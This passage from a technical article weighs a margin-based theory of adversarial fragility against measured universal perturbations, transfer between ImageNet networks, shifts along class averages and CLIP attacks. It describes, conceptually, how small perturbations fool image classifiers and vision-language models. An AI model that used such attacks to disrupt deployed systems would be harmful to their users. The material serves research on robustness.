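Other findings fit less well. The 2016 study computed five universal perturbations for one network, and no two of them had a cosine similarity above 0.1. This is still compatible with one main direction, because even with a linear classifier, a budget three times the distance to the boundary leaves room for nine perpendicular attack directions. But the study also collected the smallest perturbation for each of many images. For a linear classifier with two classes, these would all lie along a single direction. The network's perturbations instead shared a subspace, and a random vector of length 2,000 within its 100 main directions fooled 38% of new images.

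Training on perturbed images did not remove the vulnerability either. After five more epochs on a mix of clean and perturbed images, a newly computed perturbation still fooled one network on 76.2% of the photographs, down from 93.7%. Repeating the procedure did not lower the rate further. If one direction caused most of the vulnerability, training against it should have helped more.

### Transfer between networks

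In the theorems, the perturbation depends only on the training data, so it should fool every network trained on those data. The 2016 study tested this by applying each network's perturbation to the other five networks. Each perturbation could change each colour value by at most 10 out of 255.

| Perturbation computed for | Answers changed in that network | Answers changed in the other five |
|---|---|---|
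| VGG-F | 94% | 42–72% |
| CaffeNet | 93% | 40–74% |
| VGG-16 | 78% | 56–73% |
| VGG-19 | 78% | 54–74% |
| GoogLeNet | 79% | 39–46% |
| ResNet-152 | 84% | 46–51% |

Perturbations transfer between networks substantially but not completely, and they transfer best between similar designs, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19. *Art of singular vectors* found a few cases where a perturbation made for one network worked better on a second network than the second network's own perturbation did. Some of the networks' shared weakness thus seems to come from the data and some from the architecture, and the implicit-bias account covers only the part that comes from the data.

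*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) found that perturbations made for a single image also often fool other large networks when the attack doesn't target a particular wrong label. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) measured how closely the decision boundaries of different MNIST classifiers agree. In the direction of an attack on one network, that network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the original image, and a second network's boundary was within about 0.32 of that point. The gap was 0.63 if the second network had been adversarially trained. The boundaries were also close together in harmless directions, such as towards an ordinary image of another class. This suggests that the networks had learned similar functions overall, whereas the fragility theorems concern one shared weak direction.

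Transfer is also weaker evidence for margin maximisation than it first appears. According to *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (2018), the max-margin direction is adversarial for every linear classifier that separates the same data. The reason is simple. The max-margin weights are ŵ = Σᵢ λᵢyᵢxᵢ with λᵢ ≥ 0, so for any separating weights w,

w·ŵ = Σᵢ λᵢ (yᵢ w·xᵢ) > 0.

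Moving a positive point in the direction opposite to ŵ therefore lowers the output of every such classifier, however it was trained. Only the distance needed to change its prediction depends on the classifier. The same paper proves that transferable directions exist for large classes of two-layer ReLU networks, but these directions need not include the one that works for linear classifiers.

Transfer can also fail between two fragile models. Tramèr and colleagues altered images of 3s and 7s so that two central pixels had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. A linear model can't use this pattern, but a quadratic model can, by multiplying the two pixel values. Small perturbations fooled both models, but those that fooled one did not fool the other. This does not contradict the theorems, which assume nearly perpendicular clusters, because the four sign patterns form pairs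 of opposite clusters. The result shows that transfer depends on which features the models learn, not only on whether they were trained on the same images.

### The difference between class averages

The account also predicts the direction of the shared perturbation, which in the theorems is proportional to the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. When the classes are the same size, this is the direction of the difference between the two class averages. Tramèr and colleagues tested this direction without having the implicit-bias theory in mind. They trained four kinds of model to tell 3s from 7s and shifted each test image towards the other class's average by an ℓ2 distance of 4.

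| Model | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

The digits stayed easy to recognise, although some images showed a faint trace of the other digit. The fully connected network, which is closest to what the theorems cover, was almost as vulnerable as the linear model, while the convolutional network was much less vulnerable. On the full ten-digit task, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel along the same kind of direction, accuracy ranged from 2% for the linear model to 66% for the convolutional network.

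Tramèr and colleagues also trained classifiers to detect malicious Android apps from 1,000 yes-or-no features, with more than 94% accuracy. Changing fewer than ten features on average, along the difference between the class averages, reduced accuracy to 65% for a linear model and 72% for a neural network.

These results support the prediction for fairly simple models, but a shift of 4 is large given that a typical MNIST image has a length of about 9. Attacks tailored to each image reached a network's boundary with a shift of less than 2. These networks are therefore vulnerable to shifts along the difference between class averages, but much more vulnerable to shifts in some other directions.

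The experiment also does not isolate the effect of training. Tramèr and colleagues found that linear and quadratic models had low accuracy on this task whenever their weights did not align with the difference between the class averages. Any successful training method would therefore produce some vulnerability in this direction. The experiment does not test the account's more distinctive claim that ReLU networks remain this vulnerable even when a robust alternative exists.

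There is no equally direct test for large photographs. The 2016 study tried the average of all ImageNet images as a perturbation, and it worked much less well than the computed ones. This is a less direct test because the theory concerns differences between classes, which an average over all classes mostly hides.

### Width and model size

The prediction about width has the least evidence from real data. The experiment by Vardi and colleagues that supports it used two-layer networks and random inputs with random labels.

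The ImageNet classifiers allow a rough comparison of robustness across network sizes. GoogLeNet has about 7 million parameters and VGG-16 about 138 million. Universal perturbations computed for each network, limited to 10 per colour value, changed 78.9% of GoogLeNet's predictions and 78.3% of VGG-16's. The rate was 84.0% for ResNet-152, by far the deepest of the six networks. The networks differ in many ways besides size, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width, but it suggests that a twentyfold increase in parameters doesn't reliably improve robustness under ordinary training.

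Network size seems to matter in adversarial training, as in the MNIST results that Bubeck and Sellke discuss. The fragility theorems assume ordinary training, so these results neither support nor contradict them.

### Predicted and measured perturbation sizes

The theory can also be compared with experiments quantitatively. Frei and colleagues prove that a perturbation of length of order √(d/k) fools the network on data with k clusters. The inputs have length about √d, so this is about 1/√k of the input's length, up to a constant. For perpendicular, noise-free points with equally many of each label, the boundary of the two-neuron KKT network described earlier is exactly 1/√k of the input's length away from each point, so a constant of 1 is realistic in the simplest case.

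More clusters make the network more fragile, so the theory predicts the smallest perturbation when k is as large as the assumptions allow. For perpendicular centres without noise, the largest allowed k is about d/10. The table also gives figures for a small amount of noise, with standard deviation 1/√d in every coordinate.

| Images | Dimensions | Clusters allowed, no noise | Predicted size | Clusters allowed, slight noise | Predicted size |
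|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 78 | 11% | 2 | 71% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 307 | 6% | 9 | 33% |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 pixels | 150,528 | 15,052 | 0.8% | 309 | 6% |

The distance of 1.64 that Tramèr and colleagues measured on MNIST is about 18% of a typical image's length, which is close to the noise-free prediction. On CIFAR-10, the usual benchmark budget of 8 per colour value allows perturbations with an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74, or about 6% of a typical image's length. Undefended networks fail on nearly every image at that budget, so the smallest perturbation that fools them is usually below 6%.

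On ImageNet, the measured perturbations are clearly smaller than the theory predicts. According to the 2016 study, the smallest perturbation for most images, multiplied by √d, is about 20,000. Since √d is about 388, the perturbation itself has a length of about 50, which is 0.1% of the average image's length of 50,000 and one eighth of the most favourable prediction. For the theory to predict 0.1% with a constant of 1, the data would need about a million nearly perpendicular clusters, far more than 150,528 dimensions can hold.

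This does not refute the theorem, because an upper bound allows smaller perturbations. The theorem also guarantees very little at these sizes. For two equal classes of perpendicular training points, the earlier theorem by Vardi and colleagues has a proven constant of about 51. It applies to at most 1,024 points in 3,072 dimensions, where it guarantees a perturbation 1.6 times as long as the input. The 6% figure is therefore only an estimate of what the mechanism could produce. The percentages also depend on preprocessing. Subtracting the average colour roughly halves the length of a photograph and so doubles the measured percentages, which narrows the gap for ImageNet but doesn't close it.

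Comparing the two kinds of measured perturbation tells us more, because the comparison doesn't depend on the constant. In the two-neuron example, the shared direction is also the shortest way to the boundary from every training point. In the ImageNet networks, the universal perturbation was about 40 times as long as the smallest perturbation for a typical image. The researchers did not look for the shortest universal perturbation, and one that fools the network on most images must be long enough to work on the more robust ones. But even a universal perturbation a tenth as long would be four times the typical minimum.

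To fool a network on a typical image, a random perturbation needs a length of about 20,000, ten times that of the universal perturbation. The shared directions are therefore a weakness, and the implicit-bias account offers an explanation for them. But most of the vulnerability of a particular image lies in directions specific to that image, which is evidence against the shared direction as the main cause of adversarial examples in deep networks. Merged features in deeper layers, as in the feature averaging that Li and colleagues describe, might produce image-specific directions, but the theorems for two-layer networks do not establish this.

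### Defended networks and recent multimodal models

Adversarial training has made networks much more robust since these early measurements, but even the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's 2026 comparison lost about 18 percentage points of accuracy under attack.

The improvement fits the idea that ordinary training overlooks more robust solutions, but the account does not explain the remaining gap. For the clustered data in the theorems, a known network is both accurate and robust, so the only obstacle is which solution training finds. On CIFAR-10, the best defences still fail on many images even though training searches directly for robust solutions. The cause could be too little data, networks that are too small, or images whose robust features are ambiguous, and the fragility theorems do not help decide among them.

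Large models trained on much more data remain vulnerable too. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP, a family of models that learn to match images with text. They found single perturbations, which change each colour value by at most 12 out of 255, that work across images, datasets and models. The same perturbation can disrupt image classification and retrieval in CLIP models, and captioning and question answering in large vision-language models built on them.

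Universality and transfer have therefore persisted across large changes in architecture, data and scale, as one would expect if they come from something general about gradient-based training or natural images. But the theorems cannot yet explain them in these models. CLIP's transformer encoders use softmax attention and normalisation layers, which Cai and colleagues exclude. CLIP also learns from captions instead of a fixed set of classes, so its training data has no obvious counterpart to the difference between class averages, which is the direction the theorems identify.
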